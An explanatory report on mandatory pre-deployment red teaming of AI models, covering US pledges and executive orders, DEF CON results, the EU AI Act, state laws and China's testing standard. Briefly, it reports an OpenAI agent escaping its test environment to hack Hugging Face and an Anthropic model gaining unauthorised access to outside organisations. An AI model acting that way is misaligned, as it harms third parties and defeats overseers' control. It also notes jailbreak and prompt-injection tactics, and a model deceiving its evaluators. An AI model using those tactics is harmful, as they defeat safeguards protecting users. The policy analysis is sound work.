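# Mandatory red teaming of AI models before deployment

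## What AI red teaming is and how governments first asked for it

Red teaming an AI model means attacking it to find dangerous failures before other people do. The attackers can be the developer's own staff, outside specialists, government scientists, members of the public or other AI programs. For example, they might try to talk a chatbot into explaining how to grow a pathogen, or plant a hidden instruction on a web page to see whether an AI agent follows it. When red teaming is mandatory, a government requires developers to have their models tested this way, usually before release. Governments started asking for this in 2023, first through voluntary pledges and then through an American executive order that came close to creating a legal duty to test.

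Red teaming differs from a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with a scoring key. Every model gets the same questions, so the scores are comparable, but a benchmark can't reveal a failure that nobody thought to write a question about. A red teamer changes tactics after each reply and keeps going until an attack works. Red teaming is therefore good at discovering new failures but poor at comparing models, since the result depends heavily on who attacked and for how long. An audit differs from both because it checks a company or a system against an existing rule. An auditor could confirm that a company did its red teaming without ever using the model.

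The term "red team" comes from military exercises in which one group played the enemy and looked for weaknesses in the plan. Cybersecurity firms turned the practice into a business, in which clients pay hackers to break into their systems before criminals do. AI policymakers adopted the idea that defenders should commission attacks on their own systems.

Red teams often attack a model's safeguards, meaning the training, filters and monitoring that should stop the model from causing or assisting harm. Developers who publish their results mostly do so in a system card, a document released with the model that describes its abilities, tests and safeguards. To decide which models a rule covers, lawmakers usually look at training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. Training compute is a crude proxy for ability, but a developer can estimate it before training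 starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do.

### The pledges of July 2023

On 21 July 2023 President Joe Biden brought seven companies to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised to test their systems before release, partly with help from independent experts, according to the fact sheet in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

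The full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight commitments, and red teaming is the first. The companies undertook to do it both internally and externally, "drawing on independent domain experts", for every major public release within scope. They were to give significant attention to a list of risks:

- help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons
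- the discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities
- the effects of connecting a model to tools, including control of physical systems
- a model's capacity to copy itself
- societal risks such as bias and discrimination

The companies separately committed to publishing a report on each significant new model, including the results of adversarial testing. The text sets out no response to a bad result, and no company promised to hold a model back if the red team succeeded.

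The scope was narrower than the list of risks suggests. In July the pledges applied only to generative models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2. Read literally, the pledges would let a company that trailed the leaders release new models for years without red teaming any of them. Eight more companies signed in September (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI), and the White House then changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). Apple joined in July 2024.

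The pledges carried no penalty for companies that broke them. They also left open who would audit the companies or hold them to account, the Associated Press noted in PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023). In KSL's *Top AI developers commit to security testing, clear labeling of AI-generated content*, Biden's chief of staff, Jeff Zients, conceded that there was no defined recourse against a company that fell short, but promised to use "every lever" the federal government had. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the arrangement as a bridge to government action, with an executive order already in preparation.

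### Whether the companies kept them

Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each using wording from the text, and scored all 16 signatories on what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

Red teaming, the first of the eight commitments, accounted for three indicators. The companies averaged 35% on these, compared with 53% across all eight commitments. Seven of the 16 companies showed evidence of internal red teaming and eight of external. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had covered all the risks on the list, and only they scored 100%. Google, Meta and Nvidia scored 67%. Six companies scored zero, including Inflection, one of the original seven.

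A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence, so the company may have tested without disclosing it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and note that the companies never promised to publish proof, except under the commitment on public reporting. For red teaming, that excuse is weaker than it looks, because under the first commitment the companies also agreed to disclose their red-teaming procedures in their public reports. Some of the lower scorers may not have released a model that the July wording covered, which might be a better excuse. The scores also don't measure quality. A company with one outside tester for a week and a company with fifty for three months would both get the point for external red teaming, because the pledge didn't specify how much was enough.

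### The public experiment at DEF CON 31

In August 2023, three weeks after the first pledges, a public exercise at DEF CON 31, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, tested what counts as a successful attack. Three groups (AI Village, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence) invited anyone attending to attack large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The White House had announced the exercise in May and helped design it. Eight developers supplied models, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI.

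Participants had fifty minutes each and did not know whose model they were attacking. They chose from 21 challenges, such as extracting a hidden credit card number, getting the model to invent a law, or making it claim to be human. When they thought they had succeeded, they submitted the conversation, and graders decided whether it earned points. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, report 2,244 participants, 17,469 conversations and 6,384 submissions, of which the graders accepted 2,702.

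Contestants easily got chatbots to say false things. Graders judged 76% of the submitted attempts to elicit faulty maths successful, and 61% of those to elicit geographic misinformation, according to ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found*. Attempts to make a model excuse human rights violations succeeded 20% of the time. Telling the model to ignore its previous instructions, the best-known trick at the time, failed in all 580 tries. Questions with a false premise did work. One contestant asked about the economic effects of Qatar being the world's biggest iron producer, which it isn't, and the chatbot accepted the premise.

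People submitted a conversation only when they believed they had won, so these percentages measure how often a grader agreed with them. The 76% for bad arithmetic doesn't show how often an ordinary user would encounter it.

In a summary reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), the organisers also reported that the most successful strategies were hard to tell apart from normal use. For instance, claiming authority on a subject often worked. If the organisers are right, some users will make a model fail without meaning to, and a filter that looks for hostile prompts won't help them much.

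Mislove (2023), writing for the White House science office in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, said the event showed that external red teaming, long familiar in cybersecurity, could work at scale for AI. CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT* gives a more mixed account. One participant got a model to rank doctors above other professions, and the graders could not agree whether this met the challenge of making it call one group of people less valuable than another. Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant, head of safety at Cohere, called red teaming of language models "super poorly defined". Someone has to decide what counts as a failure before red teaming a chatbot, whereas a cybersecurity test can check whether the intruder got into the system.

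The exercise's challenges also dealt mostly with misinformation, bias, privacy and basic security. None covered biological weapons or self-replication, which were among the gravest risks in the pledges. No one could use the results to hold a particular company to account, because the published data did not identify the vendors and because some had supplied nearly unprotected research models while others had supplied products with extra layers of filtering.

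Public exercises have since become much larger. In spring 2025, participants in one run by the British government's AI Security Institute and the company Gray Swan made 1.8 million attempts to break 22 models and succeeded 62,000 times (Gray Swan, 2025).

### Executive Order 14110

Biden signed the promised order on 30 October 2023. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defines AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". It says that dedicated teams using adversarial methods do most of this work, often with the developer, and that the flaws might be harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour, or risks of misuse. The definition covers nearly everything that happened in Las Vegas, and it does not require the testers to be independent.

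The order's central category was the "dual-use foundation model". This is a broadly capable model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) that performs well, or could easily be modified to do so, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were weapons of mass destruction, powerful cyberattacks and escape from human control. A model fell into the category even if it had safeguards, such as filters, that blocked the dangerous uses.

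Because "serious risk" is hard to establish in advance, the order also set a provisional compute threshold. Until the Commerce Department replaced it, the reporting rules would apply to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23, presumably because a much smaller specialised model could be dangerous. The European Union's AI Act later set its own general threshold at 10^25.

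An executive order mainly directs government agencies, so Biden needed an existing statute to reach private companies. He used the Defense Production Act of 1950, which gives a president powers to make sure American industry can supply the country's defence, including the power to demand information from companies. Under the act, he told the Commerce Department to require developers of these models to make ongoing reports on their training activities, how they protected those activities, who held the model weights (the trained parameters, which amount to the model itself) and the results of red teaming.

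The order required companies to report red-team test results but did not require them to run tests, although ITPro Today described it as requiring both before release. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's standards agency, issued guidance, companies had to hand over the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on four subjects: biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. A company that had conducted no such testing could have reported that. The reporting duty was also not tied to a release date, and nothing in it allowed the government to stop a release.

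Commerce seems not to have read the reporting duty as a requirement to run tests, though it could be read that way once the NIST guidance existed. Companies were then to report how their models performed in "relevant AI red-team testing based on guidance developed by NIST", and it is hard to see how they could do so without running such tests. But when Commerce drafted its own regulation a year later, it asked for results in "relevant AI red-team testing" and left out the reference to NIST.

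### What became of the order

Commerce first sent a mandatory survey, on 26 January 2024, to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. In September 2024 it proposed making the reporting permanent. Under the draft rule in the Federal Register (2024), any company that was conducting a training run above 10^26 operations, or planned one within six months, would notify the department every quarter. The department would then send questions on required topics, including red-team results, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A separate survey would cover models trained on biological data.

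Because the legal authority came from a defence statute, Commerce had to justify these requirements in terms of military supply. It argued, for example, that officials needed red-team results to judge whether the defence industry could rely on these models and what protection the country needed against adversaries misusing them. The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and said the threshold for models was above "all or virtually all models in use".

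NIST's new US AI Safety Institute, the testing centre later renamed CAISI, issued a draft of its guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, in July 2024 and a second draft in January 2025. The guidance was voluntary, and it was still a draft when Donald Trump took office on 20 January 2025 and revoked Biden's order the same day. Commerce had not finalised its reporting rule, so the quarterly reports never began.

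The January 2024 survey is therefore the only part of the red-teaming provisions that ever bound a developer. Major developers answered it, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*. If Commerce was right that hardly any model in use had crossed 10^26 operations by September 2024, most answers probably covered plans and security measures and included few test results for models of that size. Outsiders can't check, because the Defense Production Act keeps such answers confidential. The voluntary pledges of 2023 stayed in place because Trump's revocation did not apply to them.

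## Which models must be tested before release, and what the rules demand

The reporting duty in Biden's order ended with the order, and the binding rules now come from the European Union, China and three American states. Only the EU explicitly requires adversarial testing. California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish a safety plan, follow it and summarise the risk assessments they made under it. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027. China requires companies to run a test with fixed pass marks, which mostly covers what a chatbot says to the public.

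### The testing duty in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on those "with systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. The European Commission's *Article 51* (as amended to July 2026) presumes that a model is capable enough if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a smaller model with equivalent capabilities or impact. A developer can contest the presumption by showing that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

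This threshold is a tenth of the one in Biden's order, which the American states later copied, so more models exceed it. As of May 2026, the research group Epoch AI tracked about fifteen models between 10^25 and 10^26 operations and only three above 10^26 (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5), according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS. Both counts are probably low, since developers rarely publish their training compute.

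Article 55 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model", to find and reduce systemic risks. Developers must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and intrusion.

*Recital 114* calls for evaluations "in particular prior to" a model's first release on the EU market, though Article 55 itself doesn't specify when testing must happen. Recitals guide how courts read a law but aren't binding by themselves. The same recital allows either internal or independent external testing, so a developer could satisfy the Act using only its own staff. The European Commission's *General FAQ* counts downloads, cloud services and access through an API (a connection for other people's software) as release, along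 with internal use if the developer needs the model to provide a service to others.

The developer must also keep a technical file for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Under Annex XI of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, the file covers the evaluation methods, the results and, "where applicable", the measures taken for internal or external adversarial testing. Article 55 requires adversarial testing for every model in this category, so a developer could hardly leave that part blank, despite the words "where applicable".

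A developer that breaks these rules risks a fine of €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

### How the Code of Practice turns the duty into steps

The Act doesn't specify how many people should attack a model, for how long, or what result would be bad enough to delay a launch. The Commission left these details to a Code of Practice, which it published in July 2025. Companies that sign the voluntary Code can rely on it to show that they comply with Article 55. Companies that don't sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

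The Code's Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. A company first writes a framework that sets out how it will assess risks and how much risk it will accept. For each new model it then identifies the risks, and four always need attention, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025):

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control over the model
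- offensive cyber capabilities
- harmful manipulation of people

For each risk, the company describes scenarios in which the harm could happen and then evaluates the model against them. The Code lists red teaming as one example of an evaluation method, alongside benchmarks and studies of how much a model helps a novice. It also calls for some open-ended testing to find behaviour that nobody predicted.

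The Code is stricter about the effort behind the tests. A model may fail a task because the tester gave it poor instructions or too little time, and a company might then mistake a weak test for a safe model. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, the work of bringing out everything a model can do, and match the abilities of the people who might misuse the model. That can mean giving the model extra tools and computing time, or retraining it for the task. Testers must also guard against the model deceiving them during the evaluation.

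The company then decides, under its own framework, whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the company has to add safeguards and assess the model again, or hold it back. The safeguards must withstand attacks such as jailbreaking, in which a user words a request to get around them. The Code therefore calls for adversarial testing of both the model's capabilities and its safeguards.

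Finally, the company writes a model report, which explains the assessment and why the company thinks it can release the model. The AI Office should have the report by the launch but doesn't have to approve it first. A company acting in good faith can send an interim version and deliver the full report up to 15 business days later, so some models may launch before the AI Office has the complete results.

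The chapter goes beyond the Act on outside testers. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess the model unless it is similarly safe to one that has already been through the process, or they can't find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. The first exception suits a smaller or cheaper version of an existing model, but a developer would struggle to use it for a new flagship advertised as more capable than anything before it. The second depends on how hard the company looked, which is harder for a regulator to check.

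The evaluators are entitled to much more access than a chat interface provides. This can include the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. According to CSIS, companies objected that the rule on evaluators went further than the Act. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who chaired the working group on technical risk mitigation, replied that companies should not "grade their own homework".

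Most of the relevant developers have signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. By August 2025 the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign but still had to comply with Article 55.

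### What the AI Office has done with its powers

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has only been able to enforce them since August 2026. It can now demand information, get access to a model to evaluate it, order a developer to reduce risks, impose fines, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It says it prefers informal "compliance dialogues" with developers, with the formal powers as a fallback.

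The AI Office used its formal powers quickly, sending its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies received them, according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*. Some requests dealt with the safety and security of the most advanced models, and others with copyright and transparency, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026).

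The AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about two incidents from that summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the companies had volunteered documents, which the office found insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used.

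*EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that legal experts dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. The OpenAI case suggests a reason for the dispute, since a duty that applies when a developer puts a model on the market may not cover a model that breaks out during testing.

Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that the Commission could recall a model "in extreme cases", as Cornelißen (2026) reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. So far, the only publicly known enforcement has been questions. The AI Office may also lack the staff to do much more. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

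### California's vetoed testing law and its successors

California's legislature passed a bill requiring safety testing, SB 1047, in 2024, but it did not become law. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and at least $100 million of computing. Before release, a developer would have had to assess whether its model could cause or enable a catastrophe, and record the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. The bill would have forbidden release if an unreasonable risk remained. It would also have required yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down completely.

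Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same 10^26 threshold, so the choice of models can't have been his only objection to the first bill. The more important change was in what developers had to do.

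SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mostly a disclosure law. It applies to anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 operations, but only "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must disclose anything about dangerous capabilities. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and a transparency report by the time they release each new model. California can fine them up to $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Lawmakers added a requirement for outside evaluation in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote. Developers now only have to disclose the extent to which they involved outside evaluators.

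New York narrowed its RAISE Act in a similar way. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul thought the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and signed it in December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) recounts. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It replaced the original text with one modelled on SB 53 and removed the prohibition.

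The final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. A large developer's framework must describe in detail how the company decides whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The framework must also describe how the company uses outside assessors and how it reviews its assessments before deciding to deploy. The transparency report, which can be a system card, summarises the assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators.

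The text doesn't mention adversarial testing. But the developer must comply with its own framework, and New York can fine it up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A company that promises a month of red teaming in its framework is therefore legally required to do it, while one that promises a set of benchmarks only has to run the benchmarks. This gives a cautious company some reason to promise less, although customers and journalists could read its thin framework.

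The requirements are even lighter for smaller developers. A start-up with $400 million in revenue could train a model above the threshold and would not have to include any test results in its published report. The report would give the company's website, a contact, the release date, the supported languages and outputs, the intended uses and any restrictions.

New York also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with a new office in its Department of Financial Services, naming their owners and contacts. They can't develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current statement.

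*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) counts Illinois as the third state with such a law. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* in July 2026. It uses the same thresholds as the other two states' laws and adds a yearly independent audit. The auditor can see unredacted documents and checks whether the company has complied with the law, including its duty to follow its own framework, but doesn't have to test the model. As in New York, fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*.

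The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties do not begin until 2028. The date for the transparency report is less clear. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists only the disclosure statement and whistleblower protections as starting in 2027, but the Act gives no later date for the report, so a careful developer would publish one when the law takes effect.

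### China's question banks

China's rule is older than any of these and has no compute threshold. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. A company must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. That includes nearly any public chatbot. In practice, the company needs the regulator's acceptance before launch.

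The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, in effect since 1 November 2025, describes what the assessment should contain. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, but companies follow it because the regulator uses it to judge filings. A company builds three banks of questions:

| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| General test questions covering 31 listed risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
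| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

The third bank keeps a model from passing by refusing every question. It includes questions about Chinese politics, history and culture, so a model can't avoid those subjects altogether.

The 31 risks include subversion of state power, discrimination, breaches of commercial secrecy and violations of privacy. None is specifically about biological weapons or a model escaping human control, which are central to the European and American rules. The method also differs, since most of the assessment is closer to a benchmark than to red teaming. A model can give unacceptable answers to 100 of 1,000 general questions and still pass.

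The Interim Measures set no fine of their own. They refer to penalties in China's cybersecurity, data and privacy laws, and let regulators issue warnings, order corrections or suspend a service.

### One release under five sets of rules

Suppose a developer with $1 billion in revenue in 2026 trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and plans to release it in all these places in February 2027. The model's training compute is twenty times the EU threshold and twice the American one, and the company's revenue is double the threshold for a "large" developer in the three states.

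| Place | What the developer must do before or at launch | Does the law require red teaming? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Notify the AI Office, evaluate the model, reduce the risks and complete the technical file. If it signed the Code, also use external evaluators (unless an exception applies) and send a model report. | Yes | $30 million, which is 3% of turnover |
| California | Publish a framework and follow it. Publish a transparency report with summaries of its risk assessments. | Only if its framework promises it | $1 million per violation |
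| New York | The same as in California. Also file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the new office's costs. | Only if its framework promises it | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| Illinois | File a disclosure statement and pay a fee. Publish a transparency report with machine-readable summaries. | No | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| China | Build the question banks, pass the assessment and complete the filing. | No, it requires a question-bank test | No fixed sum; regulators can suspend the service |

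The first deadline would come long before February. A developer must notify the AI Office within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the EU threshold, according to the recital reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman. This model would cross it with 5% of its training done, and the company would presumably have known that when it planned the run.

The Chinese filing might well be the last to finish, because its timing depends on the regulator. It is also the least realistic part of the example for an American developer, since the leading American companies don't offer their chatbots in mainland China.

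The company could include its EU red-team results in the transparency reports for all three states and use one framework for both California and New York. If it dropped the European launch, however, it could release the model in all three states without any red teaming, by writing a framework that relied on benchmarks alone and summarising the scores.

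## Who does the testing and who can stop a release

A model can be tested by the developer's own staff, outsiders it hires, government institutes, licensed private verifiers or independent researchers. Those with the most access tend to be the least independent. Laws that call for testing usually let the developer choose the tester. The EU's Code of Practice expects signatories to bring in independent evaluators, with exceptions, but no American law in force requires anyone outside the company to test a model.

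### Staff and hired outsiders

A developer's own red team can start months before anyone else. It can attack unfinished versions of a model, including ones without safeguards, and take each finding directly to the engineers who can fix it. But these testers work for a company that loses money when a launch is delayed, and they answer to the people who set the launch date. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for testing its newest models from months to days. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient. Automation may speed up benchmarks, but it seems less likely to speed up a person's search for unknown failures.

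Hired outsiders bring knowledge that a software company lacks. OpenAI set up its Red Teaming Network in September 2023 to recruit paid specialists in fields from chemistry to law. Some contribute as little as five to ten hours a year, which can be enough for a chemist to notice that a recipe would work, but not for a long effort to break a model's safeguards. OpenAI also decides whom to invite and what to show them, and it can require confidentiality, so a member who finds something alarming may not be free to tell anyone outside the company.

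### Government institutes and licensed verifiers

Government testers have no commercial interest in a launch, and they can draw on classified knowledge of weapons and hacking that companies lack. The two main institutes are CAISI in the United States and the AI Security Institute in Britain (UK AISI). Both depend on developers' cooperation, and neither can stop a release.

They also differ greatly in size. CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). If each employee costs $250,000 in salary and overheads, 40 people would use up the whole budget, leaving nothing for computing.

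American officials have asked that US agencies test new models before the UK AISI does, even though the UK institute is better funded. If developers agree, the UK AISI will either have less time to test or delay the launch. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) says it is also unclear whether the American rules allow developers to share models with foreign governments at all.

Several bills in Congress would have the government license private bodies, called independent verification organisations, to assess frontier developers. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes the idea, argues that AI changes too fast for fixed rules. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, he calls for "a competitive market of independent verifiers" accountable for real-world outcomes. Private firms could also pay higher salaries than a government agency can.

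But competition could also make the verifiers worse. If developers choose and pay them, a verifier that delays launches will lose clients to one that doesn't. Credit rating agencies had the same problem before the 2008 financial crisis. A government could reduce it by assigning verifiers to companies, though that would leave less of a market. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) also questions whether a new industry is needed, since there are only about five frontier developers and a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent.

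### Independent researchers and the safe harbor

Independent researchers choose their own questions and can publish findings the developer dislikes. Unlike the contestants at DEF CON, they usually have no permission to attack the model. Many developers' terms of service forbid attempts to get around safeguards, so a researcher who tries may lose their account. In the United States, researchers also worry about laws against hacking and bypassing digital locks.

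In March 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies offer a "safe harbor" made up of two promises. The legal promise is not to sue people who test a model in good faith and follow rules on disclosing what they find. The technical promise is not to suspend those people's accounts, or at least to offer a fair appeal. The technical promise matters more day to day, because a company can close an account in seconds and rarely sues anyone.

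To guard against criminals posing as researchers, Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or other trusted bodies could vet applicants, and their proposed legal promise would cover only people who followed the disclosure rules. Companies have granted part of what they asked for. After seeing a draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its legal protection to research on model vulnerabilities and academic work on model safety. Several other developers protected conventional security research, such as finding a flaw in a server, but not attempts to elicit harmful answers.

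Even a complete safe harbor would do little to improve testing before release, because independent researchers normally get access to a model when the public does. They are better suited to finding problems that earlier testers missed.

Before Anthropic launched Fable 5 in 2026, the US government, the UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours in total attacking its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None found a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of requests, but Anthropic warned at launch that narrower jailbreaks would exist. Researchers soon reported a way past the safeguards, and the US government responded by forcing the model off the market.

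### From testing agreements to an executive order

American government testing began in August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic each voluntarily agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release. The institute and its British counterpart then jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

The institute continued under Trump and was renamed CAISI in June 2025. The next month, his AI Action Plan assigned it to evaluate frontier models for national security risks in partnership with developers. CAISI signed further testing agreements in May 2026, but neither these nor the plan required developers to wait for the results before releasing a model.

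By then Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities, and the White House was drafting an order on such models. Trump postponed a signing ceremony on 21 May over concerns about American competitiveness. The final order cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

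Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. It gives the main role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which specialises in codebreaking and electronic spying. Officials were to develop classified benchmarks of models' hacking abilities, and the NSA's director would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". CAISI's parent agency, NIST, has only a consulting role. The benchmarks don't cover biological weapons or loss of control.

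The order also told officials to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under it, developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which the government would help select. The order counts back from this limited release, although news reports often describe the period as 30 days before public release. The public could therefore wait longer than 30 days.

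Under one clause, nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limits what officials can do under the order but doesn't stop them from using other laws, as the Commerce Department did ten days later.

### The holds of summer 2026

In a letter on 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, including its own employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter reportedly followed an American company's warning to senior officials that researchers had got past the safeguards and reached the model's hacking abilities.

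Anthropic said that the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. It argued that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government applied that standard to everyone. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the government did not publish the letter at the time. Outsiders therefore had little besides Anthropic's account to judge by.

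The legal basis was also doubtful. Commerce relied partly on its power over emerging technologies and partly on rules about foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown points out that Commerce said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which would be unnecessary if Commerce already had that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

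Commerce let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman report that Anthropic had added safeguards. The withdrawal may leave a court with no reason to decide whether Commerce had the power to impose the controls.

On 26 June OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only as a preview for a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch but changed it at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given the "green light", and the broad launch followed the next day, 13 days after the preview.

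### Whether the voluntary scheme became licensing

In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner argues that the administration was in effect licensing AI models by deciding what standards they had to meet, who could use them early and when the public could have them. He sees the action against Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer, and OpenAI's agreement two weeks later as voluntary only in name.

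The timing supports him, since OpenAI postponed a planned launch when asked and went ahead after the government agreed. Refusing would have been reckless when a competitor had just lost its best product. Conner, a critic of the administration, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

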